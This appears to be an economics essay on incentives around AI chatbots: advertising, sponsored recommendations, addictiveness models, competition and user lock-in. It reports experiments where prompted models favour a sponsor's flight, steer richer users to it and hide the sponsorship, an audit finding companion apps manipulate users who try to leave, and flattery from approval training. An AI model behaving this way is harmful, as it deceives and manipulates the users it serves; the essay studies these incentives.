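These results show what a short instruction could do if a travel site wrote one for its own assistant, or if OpenAI let sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says it doesn't, so the results don't describe the current ads in ChatGPT. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments are good evidence that a paying party can make a chatbot act against its user's interests. But they are only indirect evidence that payers reward engagement, because none of them measured whether a model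 tried to prolong the conversation.

A provider that tracks scores on ordinary quality tests could miss a large change in what its chatbot recommends. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to serve ads lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2 per cent.

### Repeating the experiments

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on 12 models, with 100 trials per model per experiment. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the other two were OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsor's flight in an average of 47 per cent of trials, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The OpenAI models averaged 53 per cent. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsor's flight more often to richer users. The main finding therefore holds for models the original study did not test.

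The replication's first numbers were badly wrong because of three mistakes in its own code. Like the original researchers, the team used another language model as a judge to classify the replies. The code cut one judge off before it finished, so it returned nothing, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7 per cent. The code also ignored a field where some of the tested models put their answers, so it stored blank replies. Finally, the judge could see the models' private reasoning and treated the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, so concealment of sponsorship came out at 3 per cent, against about 96 per cent in the original study. The team corrected all three mistakes before reporting its results. They don't count against the original study, except that its written description was too brief to prevent them.

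The results still depended on the choice of judge after the corrections. Three judges read the same replies and put the sponsored rate at 47, 65 and 71 per cent, and the share of replies that concealed a sponsorship at 33, 34 and 5 per cent. Many models do favour sponsors when prompted, but the exact rates are uncertain, especially for concealment.

The payday loan figures need even more caution. Maier and colleagues report that the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 out of 1,000. But they counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, so even a warning against payday loans would count. They checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 per cent. Thirty replies are too few to show this, because finding no errors in them would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent.

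The team also varied the commission and the user's wealth in trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model barely responded to the commission. In common-agency terms, the decision-maker is the company, which weighs the offers and then acts on them through the instructions it writes for the model.

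Users could undo most of the effect. When some trials added a request to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the sponsored rate fell to 1 per cent in the open-weight models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. The table may not explain most of this drop, despite the paper's title. When users asked for the cheapest acceptable flight and told the model not to discuss sponsorship, without mentioning a table, the rate in the open-weight models was 2.4 per cent. But the people most at risk are those who don't suspect that they need to make such requests.

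### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI argues that advertising helps keep ChatGPT free for people who can't or won't pay. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models this trade-off and partly supports the argument.

In the model, a single company offers plans that differ in quality q, advertising intensity a and price. Users' valuations of quality, θ, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user's benefit is θq(1 − δa) minus the price, where δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys, for instance by biasing the advice or making people reluctant to share private details. Quality costs the company q²/2 per user. Advertising earns it λqa + r(a − a²/2), where r scales the revenue that doesn't depend on quality and λ determines how much more an ad is worth when the service is better.

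With subscriptions alone, the company gives users with θ above 0.5 a quality of 2θ − 1 and gives the other half nothing. Many users in that lower half would pay for a basic plan, but a good cheap plan would tempt the company's best customers to switch to it. Advertising gives the company more reason to improve a cheap plan, because better service on it also earns money from advertisers.

One of the paper's illustrations sets δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15. The formulas then divide users into four groups.

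| Valuation θ | Plan once the company sells ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | No useful service | No change |
| 0.25 to 0.67 | Full advertising | Better off |
| 0.67 to 0.85 | Some advertising | Worse off |
| 0.85 to 1 | No advertising | Worse off |

About 42 per cent of users gain, including some who would otherwise have had no useful service, and a third lose. Users at the top lose even though they see no ads and get the same quality as before, because the plans just below theirs have become worse and the company can charge these users more to stay. In this example, a user with θ = 0.9 pays about 7 per cent more for the same service. This resembles Bernheim and Whinston's result that a decision-maker earns more when the parties paying it disagree more. Here, the company profits from some users' dislike of ads because they pay to avoid them.

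Limiting advertising can help or hurt users. In an example where full advertising destroys nine-tenths of the product's quality (δ = 0.9), which seems extreme, total user benefit is 0.032 with unlimited advertising, 0.042 with none, and 0.049 if the company can use at most 78 per cent of full intensity. In markets where some users get no useful service even with ads, introducing a slight limit lowers total user benefit, because it takes service away from people who had only just gained it. Cheaper computing is more clearly good for users. It leads the company to improve its service and show fewer ads, and leaves nobody worse off.

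The model leaves out rivals, who might stop the company from raising the price of its ad-free plan. It also assumes that users know exactly how much advertising harms them, so nobody accepts a biased recommendation without realising it. And a low θ may mean that a user is poor or just has little use for a chatbot, so the model can't show whether the gains go to the people OpenAI has in mind. Still, the argument about free access is serious. A ban on ads could leave some people without a chatbot, and we would miss this if we compared the free tier with an ideal free product that nobody offers.

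### Do advertisers want trustworthy answers?

Advertisers might also restrain the provider themselves, because an ad is worth less in a product people don't trust. In the earlier example, suppose pressure for engagement costs advertisers and investors 8x² in lost trust. Their joint gain is then 8x − 8x², which is highest at x = 0.5. Users lose 4 instead of 16, even though nobody has given their losses any weight.

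An individual advertiser has much less reason to protect users' trust than advertisers have as a group. If one of 100,000 advertisers gets an undeserved recommendation, it keeps all the revenue from the sale but bears almost none of the damage to trust. The provider has more reason to protect trust because it earns money from all the advertisers and wants to keep selling ads in future years. On this argument, OpenAI has a commercial reason to protect people's trust, which it calls its "North Star".

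Advertisers benefit when users trust an AI's answers, whether or not the answers deserve it. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang in which putting an advertising label on a product that users were looking for reduced their trust in the AI. A provider that judged itself only by trust scores might decide to make its labels less noticeable. Ji and colleagues also cite evidence that users can miss sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot discloses them. Advertisers' interest in trust therefore protects users from ads they notice and resent, but much less from biased recommendations they mistake for honest advice.

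## Providers competing for limited attention

The third premise is that a provider gains at its rivals' expense if it alone pushes engagement. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) presents an economic model in which this is true, but competition still helps users in some cases and hurts them in others, depending largely on whether they have attention to spare. The paper is about services such as social media and online games. Chatbots fit its assumptions less well, because many people rely on one chatbot and the total time people spend with chatbots is still growing fast.

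### Worse to join, harder to put down

The model has one user and K providers, whose services are free. Each provider chooses its addictiveness, d, which can be zero or more. The user sees these choices, decides which services to join, and then divides her attention among them. If she gives attention a₁ to the first service, a₂ to the second and so on, her payoff is

Payoff = u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) + … − C(a₁ + a₂ + …)

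Here u is the value she gets from a service, and C is the cost of her attention, including the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Her total attention can't exceed her capacity, A. If she joins no service, her payoff is zero. A provider earns one unit of revenue for each unit of attention it gets, as if it sold ads by the minute.

Ichihashi and Kim make three assumptions about u:

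- More attention always adds value, but each extra minute adds less than the one before.
- Higher addictiveness lowers the value of the service at any given amount of attention, and a high enough level makes it not worth joining.
- Higher addictiveness raises the value of one more minute.

Habits can produce the effects described in both the second and third assumptions, even though the two sound contradictory. Suppose past use of a service raises a user's standard for it, so that she needs 40 minutes to feel as satisfied as she once did after 20. The service has become worse for her, yet she has more reason to stay for the next 20 minutes. The simplest formula with this property is u = v(a − d), where the first d units of attention only bring her back to where she would have started with a harmless service.

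The paper's other example is closer to a chatbot with a long memory. A service collects personal data when a user joins, which reduces her privacy somewhat, and then uses the data to make every minute of use more valuable.

The user in this model knows how addictive a service is when she decides whether to join, but can't resist it afterwards. She resembles the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who has a reflective and an impulsive self, except that her reflective self decides only whether to join.

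### Stealing attention and keeping the user

With a single monopolist, let A₀ be the attention the user would give the service at d = 0 if she had unlimited time. If her capacity is below A₀, she already spends all of it on the service, so the monopolist has no more attention to gain. If her capacity is higher, the monopolist raises d until she either uses all of it or is about to refuse to join.

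In Proposition 1, the provider sets d = min{d_A(A), d_P(A)}, where d_A is the lowest level that exhausts the user's capacity A and d_P is the highest level at which she still joins. More spare time can therefore hurt her, since her payoff rises with capacity up to A₀, then falls, and is zero from some higher capacity A₁ onward.

With two or more providers, d never stays at zero. Suppose they all start with d at zero. The early minutes on each service are the most valuable, so the user strictly prefers to join every service. One provider can therefore raise its d slightly without losing her, and she then moves some of her time to it from the others. This business stealing benefits the provider even if her total attention doesn't change.

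Competition also pushes in the other direction. A user with several services can drop one and spend the time on the rest, so each provider has to leave her enough value to make its service worth keeping. Under monopoly, she has no other service to use, so she puts up with more.

Proposition 2 says where these forces balance. In the only equilibrium, all K providers choose the same positive addictiveness d*, at which the user is indifferent between joining all of them and joining one fewer:

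V(K, d*) = V(K − 1, d*)

V(n, d) is the best payoff the user can get from n services that all have addictiveness d. A provider that set its addictiveness above d* would lose her, and one that set it below d* would keep her but get less of her time.

### A worked example

The paper's illustration uses u = 1 − exp(−(a − d)) and an attention cost of 0.5a. For a single service with d = 0, the marginal benefit of attention is exp(−a) and the marginal cost is 0.5. The two are equal at A₀ = ln 2, or about 0.693.

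Suppose the user's capacity is 0.6. A monopolist sets d = 0, and she gets 1 − exp(−0.6) − 0.3, or about 0.151. If there are two rivals, she gives each of them 0.3. Her attention costs 0.3 in total whether she joins one or both, so it drops out of the equation for d*:

2[1 − exp(−(0.3 − d))] = 1 − exp(−(0.6 − d))

This gives exp(−d) = 2exp(−0.3) − exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.933, so d is about 0.070, and she gets about 0.112. The table compares this with a capacity of 1.0 and adds a company that owns both services and bundles them.

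| Capacity | Market | Addictiveness d | Attention per service | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One service | 0 | 0.6 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | Two rivals | 0.070 | 0.3 | 0.112 |
| 0.6 | Two services, one owner | 0 | 0.3 | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | One service | 0.307 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two rivals | 0.163 | 0.5 | 0.072 |
| 1.0 | Two services, one owner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.287 |

At an attention capacity of 0.6, two rivals serve the user worse than one monopolist does. The rivals don't gain any attention either, since each receives 0.3 at d = 0.070, the same as if both had stayed at d = 0, where the user's welfare would have been 0.218.

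At a capacity of 1.0, the ranking reverses. The monopolist has to raise d to 0.307 to get all of her attention, which in this example also leaves her with nothing. The rivals stop at 0.163 because she would drop one of them if d went any higher. Monopoly and rivalry are equally good for her at a capacity of 2 ln 1.5, or about 0.811.

Proposition 3 extends this to other formulas. If capacity is at or below A₀, rivals choose higher addictiveness than a monopolist would, and the user is strictly worse off than under the monopolist. If capacity is at or above A₁, rivals choose lower addictiveness, and the user is at least as well off. Between A₀ and A₁, the result depends on the formulas.

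In the proof of the low-capacity half, a user facing two rivals is indifferent between having both services and having one, so her payoff is what she would get from just one service with positive d. The monopolist also offers her one service, but with d = 0.

### Is it the rivalry or the second service?

Moving from one service to two changes both the number of competing companies and the number of services available. Proposition 4 separates these effects by comparing K rivals with a single owner of the same K services. Joint ownership is better for the user if her capacity is low enough. It is also better at any given capacity if there are enough services and the first moments spent on each one are extremely valuable. If her capacity is high enough, rivalry is at least as good for her.

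Under this comparison, the reversal in the worked example disappears. At a capacity of 1.0, the owner of both services sets d = 0, because the user would spend up to 1.386 on two harmless services. She gets 0.287, compared with 0.072 from the rivals. So the rivals beat the monopolist at that capacity only because they offered two services. With these formulas, joint ownership is better for her at every capacity below 2, and at 2 or above she gets zero either way.

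That isn't a general argument for mergers, because it assumes that every minute of attention burdens her equally. Suppose instead that giving total attention a reduces her welfare by a²/2 and there is no fixed limit on her time. A single owner of both services then raises d to about 0.226 and leaves her with no net benefit, while two rivals stop at about 0.085 and leave her with a net benefit of about 0.22. Each additional minute now burdens her more than the last, so dropping one service makes time on the other less burdensome. Quitting is therefore a better option than before, and the rivals have to offer her more to keep her.

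The finding that a monopolist chooses zero addictiveness at low capacity also depends on how a tie is broken. At a capacity of 0.6, any addictiveness level d up to about 0.243 would bring the monopolist the same attention, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the level its user likes best. If it picked the level she likes least, she would get nothing, and competition would help her even when attention was scarce. Ichihashi and Kim respond that raising addictiveness usually costs the firm something, and even a small cost would lead the monopolist to choose zero.

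### A limit that both providers would welcome

Suppose a provider has to pay to make its service more addictive, for instance by employing engineers to tune its notifications. In the paper, this cost is κγ(d), where κ sets how expensive addictiveness is overall and γ rises ever more steeply with d. For any capacity, even an unlimited one, there is a threshold κ* (Proposition 5). If κ is at or above κ*, rivals choose higher addictiveness than a joint owner would, and the user is worse off than under a joint owner.

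To see why, return to the capacity of 0.6 and suppose that addictiveness costs each provider 5d². The user divides her time so that an extra minute is worth the same on both services, which means that the first provider gets

a₁ = 0.3 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Each provider therefore gains half a unit of attention per unit of d, all from its rival. It raises d until the marginal cost, 10d, reaches one half, at d = 0.05. A joint owner would spend nothing, because moving attention between its own services earns nothing. Each cell below lists the first provider's profit, the second provider's profit and the user's payoff.

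| | Second provider at d = 0 | Second provider at d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| First provider at d = 0 | 0.3000, 0.3000; user 0.218 | 0.2750, 0.3125; user 0.181 |
| First provider at d = 0.05 | 0.3125, 0.2750; user 0.181 | 0.2875, 0.2875; user 0.142 |

The profits have the same structure as those in the two-chatbot game at the start. Raising d alone gains a provider 0.0125 and costs its rival twice that, and if both do it, each ends up 0.0125 worse off. Corollary 1 follows. When κ is at or above κ*, every provider earns more if none of them may exceed the addictiveness that a joint owner would choose, which in this example is zero. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that providers might agree to let users hide the number of "likes" or to stop infinite scrolling. (In their model, limiting users' time or charging for access can also lower addictiveness.)

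If addictiveness cost the providers nothing, they would have much less reason to agree to the limit. At a capacity of 0.6, each would earn 0.3 with or without it, so only the user would gain. The familiar account, in which companies compete until they are all worse off, holds only if addictiveness is expensive or does damage later.

Making a chatbot addictive may not be expensive. Training a model on users' approval may make it flatter them somewhat even if the provider doesn't intend it, and the provider then has to pay for the testing and retraining needed to remove the flattery.

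### Where the comparison with a commons fails

This looks like the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so together they graze too many cows. Here the shared resource is attention, and each provider takes more of it by raising d. Ichihashi and Kim credit Oehmke and Zawadowski with an earlier version of the comparison, for firms that make their products complicated to capture attention.

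But the user, unlike the pasture, can refuse to join. Giving a commons a single owner is a standard remedy, since a herder who owned the whole pasture would have no reason to overgraze it. In this model, a single owner can make things worse, because a monopolist may choose higher addictiveness than rivals would when its user has nowhere else to go.

Overgrazing also leaves the herders with less grass. In the basic version of the model, by contrast, rival providers divide the same total attention no matter how addictive their products become, and the damage falls on the user.

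### How many chatbots people use

Business stealing can occur only when a user divides her time among several services. Ichihashi and Kim note that if she could join only one, she would join a service with d = 0. Once she had joined, the provider would have no time to take from rivals, so it could compete only by being the service she would choose.

Chatbot users look better protected from competition for their attention than social media users, though the figures depend on how researchers count use. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), from the app-data company Apptopia, reports that 86 per cent of American users used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent used two and 3 per cent used more, counting only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. The February 2026 edition, which used a looser count, put the share using two or more at about 20 per cent.

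Surveys show much more overlap. About half of American adults ever use an AI chatbot (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The shares who use each individual chatbot add up to 116 per cent of adults (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026), so the average user has more than two. But "ever use" includes chatbots that someone opens only twice a year.

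The most informative survey is Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, which asked 1,999 American users which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 per cent named different assistants for different tasks. This figure is probably higher than Apptopia's partly because app data miss browser use, and much office work happens in a browser. The survey also drew on an online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than most users. Even so, more than half of the users surveyed rely mainly on one assistant.

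People who do use several assistants often divide them by task. Claude was the main assistant for 33 per cent of people who used AI for coding, but for only 7 per cent of users overall. If someone picks the assistant that writes the best code, a provider gains little of her coding time by making its chatbot harder to leave.

Apptopia also looked directly for business stealing. It compared the average time that users of one chatbot app spent in it, on days when they used it, in the month before and the month after they downloaded another. In three of the four pairs of apps it examined, that time rose. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who added Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT.

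The comparison had no control group, and people may download a second chatbot just when a new project leads them to use AI more, which would hide some of the time the new app took from the old one. The comparison also measured minutes only on days when people used the app, so it missed people who opened the old app on fewer days. But if chatbots mainly took time from one another, time in the old app should have fallen in more than one in four cases.

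Evidence from software developers is similar. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where apps buy access to many companies' language models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own previous model dropped, but use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any visible loss to the models most like it. The data cover only three months in early 2025 and come mostly from coding and character-chat apps. Developers who pay for every request are also not the people the first premise is about. Still, the data show that a successful new model can grow without taking its users from rivals.

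### Is attention to chatbots scarce?

The model's outcome depends on whether an addictive feature adds to the total time people spend or only moves it between services. Ichihashi and Kim point out that a low A can represent either a person with little time or a feature that does little to prolong her use.

The total time people spend with chatbots is not fixed yet. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. While the total grows this fast, a provider can gain many hours of use without taking any from another chatbot. This is closer to the model's high-capacity case, in which competition tends to hurt users less than monopoly does. Even then, a provider may make its product more addictive to increase the total.

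British adults spent an average of four and a half hours a day online in 2025, only 10 minutes more than the year before, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025). If time online grows that slowly while time with chatbots doubles, chatbots are probably replacing other online activities. Someone who uses only one chatbot may also use several video, social and gaming apps, and in the model all of these would be the chatbot's rivals.

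Search engines seem to be losing some attention to chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used browsing records from 45,386 American households. It found that ChatGPT use rose after February 2025, when everyone got access to its search feature, and that conventional searches fell from March to July. People who started using ChatGPT after the feature opened to everyone also cut their searches sooner. This doesn't establish the cause, because households choose when to start, perhaps because they suddenly have more to look up. If chatbots do take time from search engines, they may do so by answering faster, which is not addictiveness in the model's sense.

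A chatbot can even free up people's time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing on home computers from 2021 to 2024. They compared households whose earlier browsing habits made ChatGPT more or less useful to them, which helps separate its effect from whatever led people to adopt it. Adopting ChatGPT did not change the time households spent on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT, but it raised the leisure share of their browsing by about 30 percentage points. The economists infer that people got more done in the same time and used the gain for leisure.

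The data exclude phones and end before ChatGPT had advertising, and some of that extra leisure may have gone to the feeds that people say they want to use less. But a tool that frees time doesn't fit a model in which every service only consumes time. Companion apps, which offer company for its own sake, fit the model much better.

### Does longer use pay?

Providers in the model earn more from every extra minute of attention. The results hold even if that minute earns only a little, because Ichihashi and Kim allow for any revenue that rises with a provider's own share of attention. They would not hold if an extra minute lost money, because a provider would then want people to sign up but use the service sparingly, and would have no reason to choose a positive d.

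Chatbot subscribers on a flat monthly fee can use more computing without paying more. In Zou's survey, 32 per cent of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, as did 34 per cent of Claude's and 18 per cent of Gemini's.

Free users bring in some advertising revenue, but not much so far. OpenAI's post-holiday advertising revenue, at an annual rate of $3 billion, comes to about $2.50 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Whether an additional conversation earns more than it costs to run probably depends on whether there is a relevant ad to show in it.

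A provider that sells ads can also respond to an addictive rival by showing fewer ads, a response the model leaves out. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives the example of a competitor to Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content. The competitor's users stay longer in each session but come back less often. Instagram may then show fewer ads to compete for their time, and could even end up with more use than before. Pressure from an addictive rival may therefore lead, in part, to a better product for users.

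Businesses that buy access to a model usually pay by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. According to Fradkin's figures, a million tokens cost $3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $1.25 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Under this pricing, more use brings the provider more revenue, but the customer sees every extra token on the bill.

A companion app that rents its model from another company also pays by usage, so a user on a flat subscription costs the app more money the longer they chat. Yet *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which audited how the six most-downloaded companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes, found recurring patterns of emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to leave. If the apps' makers intend this, they presumably expect longer conversations to have benefits beyond the added minutes of use, such as stronger habits and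 renewed subscriptions.

### Must engaging features make the product worse?

Many engaging features don't require a provider to sacrifice quality for attention, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. A chatbot that answers correctly, or remembers that its user is allergic to nuts, attracts more people and makes each additional minute with it more useful.

Ichihashi and Kim also solve a version of the model with features of this kind, assuming they cost money to provide. A better feature both attracts the user and wins time from rivals, so the two forces work together. Competing providers offer higher quality than a joint owner would, and the user is better off under competition however much attention she has. Much of the competition between chatbots over accuracy, speed and the ability to finish long tasks seems to be of this kind.

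Manipulative goodbyes are closer to addictiveness as the paper defines it. Someone who knew that an app would show her pleas to stay whenever she tried to leave would be less willing to install it, but might use it for longer once she had.

Flattery fits neither version, because users may prefer a chatbot that flatters them even if it leaves them worse off, as experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. To a provider, flattery therefore looks like quality, since it may both attract users and hold them. Competition would then increase flattery, as it does accuracy. Competition for users restrains only the harms that they notice and mind when they choose a service, and some users ignore such harms altogether, like those modelled in *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026).

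## Why dissatisfied users may stay

The fourth premise is that users do not leave a product because it puts engagement ahead of their welfare. Some may not consider the harm when they choose a product. Others might be glad if the product disappeared but would lose too much by quitting alone. Providers can also make quitting harder. But users can easily download a rival chatbot, and paying customers switch often.

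### Users who ignore the harm

Banchio and colleagues model two social media platforms, a dominant incumbent and a smaller entrant. Each chooses what share of its content is harmful but engaging. Such content keeps people on the platform longer but leaves them worse off, for example by making them anxious. Users then join one platform or neither, and a platform earns more the longer its users stay.

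A share ρ of users are rational, here meaning that they take the harm from content into account when choosing a platform. The rest are naive and ignore it. If both platforms choose the same h, everyone prefers the incumbent, though its advantage may be tiny.

In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, a user spends 6 + 2h units of time on the incumbent, and her true welfare there is 10 − 15h + h². If she joins neither platform, her welfare is zero. An incumbent without a rival could set h to about 0.70, where rational users are only just willing to join, and get 7.4 units of time from each user. Or it could set h to 1, lose the rational users, and get 8 units from each naive user. If ρ is the share of users who are rational, setting h to 1 earns more when 8(1 − ρ) is above 7.4, or when fewer than about 7.5 per cent of users are rational.

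If a new entrant could give users a welfare of 3.25 by showing no harmful content, the incumbent has to match that to be sure of keeping rational users. It must therefore cut h to 0.46 and accept 6.9 units of time per user. Restraint now means giving up more user time than before, so the incumbent settles on it only if more than about 13 per cent of users are rational. The table gives the average welfare calculated from the paper's formulas.

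| Share of rational users | Incumbent alone | Incumbent and entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | naive −4, rational 0 | naive −4, rational 0 |
| 10% | naive 0, rational 0 | naive −3.8, rational 0.2 |
| 20% | naive 0, rational 0 | naive 3.25, rational 3.25 |

At 5 per cent, the incumbent sets h to 1 with or without competition. Rational users join the entrant, but because they have no better alternative, it adds harmful content until they are barely better off than with no platform.

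At 20 per cent, competition helps everyone, including naive users. All users join the incumbent, which sets h at 0.46 because it would otherwise lose the rational ones to the entrant. The entrant therefore restrains the incumbent even though it has no users in this equilibrium.

Competition does damage at 10 per cent. An incumbent alone would keep everybody by setting h at 0.70, but with a rival it can't rely on keeping rational users at that level. If it always set h to 1, the entrant would offer rational users almost nothing, and the incumbent could profitably win them back. Neither platform can settle on a single choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random within a range, and the incumbent sets h to 1 about 95 per cent of the time.

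### How a better rival can hurt everyone

The same formulas show why users leaving a dominant platform can make things worse. Suppose the share of rational users is still 10 per cent and the entrant is weak, offering users only 1.25 even without harmful content. The incumbent can match that offer with h at 0.61. It then earns 7.22 from all users, slightly more than the 7.20 it would earn from naive users alone at h = 1, so it keeps everyone, and everyone gets 1.25.

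Then the entrant improves, so that a harmless version of it would be worth 2. To be certain of keeping rational users, the incumbent would have to cut h to 0.55, which would earn it only 7.11. It earns more by focusing on naive users, so it sets h to 1 about 90 per cent of the time. Most rational users move to the entrant, but because the incumbent is now usually a very bad alternative, the entrant can also add harmful content without losing them. Naive users' average welfare falls from 1.25 to about −3.5, and rational users' from 1.25 to about 0.24, even though the entrant could offer a better product than before.

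Banchio and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given set of preferences, users are better off in an equilibrium where they all join the incumbent than in one where some join the entrant, however small the incumbent's advantage. They offer X only as a possible illustration, since some users who minded its content moved to Threads or Bluesky and left X to cater to people who minded less.

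An awareness campaign could reverse the damage in the worked example. If it raised the share of rational users from 10 to 12 per cent, the incumbent would earn only 7.04 from naive users alone, so it would go back to setting h at 0.55 to keep everyone, and all users would get 2. But a campaign that raised the share from 5 to 7 per cent would help only the people it persuaded, because the incumbent would still set h to 1 for the others.

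Even a loose limit on harmful content can work. Suppose the law caps h at 0.9 and 10 per cent of users are again rational. The most the incumbent can earn from naive users alone falls to 7.02, less than the 7.11 it earns from everyone at h = 0.55. It therefore has reason to choose 0.55, far below the legal limit.

Both policies leave the incumbent with the whole market. If the entrant then closed because it couldn't cover its costs, the incumbent would raise h to 0.70 and user welfare would fall back to zero. The model's best outcome, with no harmful content anywhere, requires enough rational users and an incumbent with no advantage.

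These thresholds are low because harmful content raises use only modestly in the example. If people spent twice as much time at h = 1 as at the level of h that would keep rational users, the incumbent would abandon rational users unless they made up at least half of all users. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites evidence that up to 60 per cent of social media users have self-control problems. The share who are naive in the model's sense could be much lower, because a person can have poor self-control and know it, like the user with two selves, who stays away when she expects a session to go badly.

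Customers' influence on a provider also depends more on how much they spend than on how many they are. Business customers who test a chatbot before buying it may be few, but a provider can't afford to lose them if they bring in a large part of its income. This makes the worst outcomes less likely for a general assistant than for a companion app that earns its money from lonely people.

### Wanting everyone to leave

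Banchio and colleagues get similar results if every user understands the harm but some are captive to the incumbent, for instance because they fear missing out. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) measured this fear in money. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers then drew an offer at random, which a student could receive only if her earlier answers implied that she would accept it.

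| What users would be giving up | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account, with everyone else still there | $55 | $47 |
| Their own account, when other participants had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform for all participants on campus, themselves included | −$24 | −$6 |

The first two rows are the average payments users wanted. The negative figures mean users would, on average, have paid for everyone to leave together. Non-users were willing to pay even more.

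A TikTok user in this experiment would lose $55 if only they left and gain $24 if everybody left. Being off TikTok is therefore $79 worse for that user when everyone else is still on it than when everyone is off it. This means a provider can keep users who wish its product did not exist, and can even gain users by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues point out, for example, that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X hides full threads.

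Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. In the payment task, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. When the researchers asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it. A month without TikTok on one campus differs from a world without TikTok, which may explain part of the gap, but I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The students are also not typical of all users, and some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take time away from social media together. Still, the difference between leaving alone and leaving together is too large to dismiss because of these doubts.

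### Is there a trap for chatbot users?

Most people use a chatbot alone, so quitting doesn't cut them off from their friends. In this respect a chatbot resembles the map app that Bursztyn and colleagues included for comparison. Only 5 per cent of participants wanted a world without the map app, and none of them gave fear of missing out as their reason for using it.

But people can also fear falling behind. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers, asking how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. The amount parents would pay rose by more than 60 per cent as the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

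The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a quantitative test taken without it. The warning changed what parents believed and raised from 44 to 57 per cent the share who would prefer a world where no student could use AI, but it had almost no effect on what they would pay. This looks like the social media trap, except that people stay because of grades rather than friends.

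The parents' stated reasons make the case less clear. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that, among parents who supported a ban but let their child use AI, 20 per cent mentioned falling behind, while more than 70 per cent said AI would help their child in the short run. These parents may simply think the immediate help is worth the later risk.

More importantly, this pressure pushes people toward AI in general rather than toward a particular product. A student who leaves TikTok for a rival loses the classmates who stayed, but a parent who is afraid that her daughter will fall behind could pick a chatbot that guides students through a problem without giving them the answer. The field experiment behind the warning also tested such a tutor and found little or no harm to later learning. So fear of falling behind can stop people from giving up chatbots altogether,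 but it doesn't stop them from switching to a better one.

### Memory and attachment

A chatbot becomes more useful as it accumulates information about its user, and a user who leaves loses some of that usefulness. Zou lists conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files among the things that make switching harder. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it already had information about him, including that he was "crazy about birds", and he didn't want to explain himself to another model.

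Suppose a rival chatbot would be worth $3 a month more to a user, but giving it the information her current one has stored about her would take effort that she values at $30. Switching is worthwhile only if she expects to use the rival for more than ten months. If she doesn't, her current provider can let its product fall somewhat behind without losing her. The stored memory is still useful to her, so a provider that offers it isn't necessarily trying to trap anyone.

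Some users also become attached to a model's personality. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found a high rate of attachment in Japanese posts reacting to OpenAI's move of users from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The paper argues that such bonds make it harder for a provider to withdraw or change a model, and may lead it to keep an old one with known safety problems. Users of the companion app Replika described something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play.

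Attachment to a model differs somewhat from loyalty to the company, because the company can anger attached users by changing the model. This gives those users some power over the company, but they may use it to resist a change that would be good for them, such as a less flattering tone.

### Apps that argue with goodbyes

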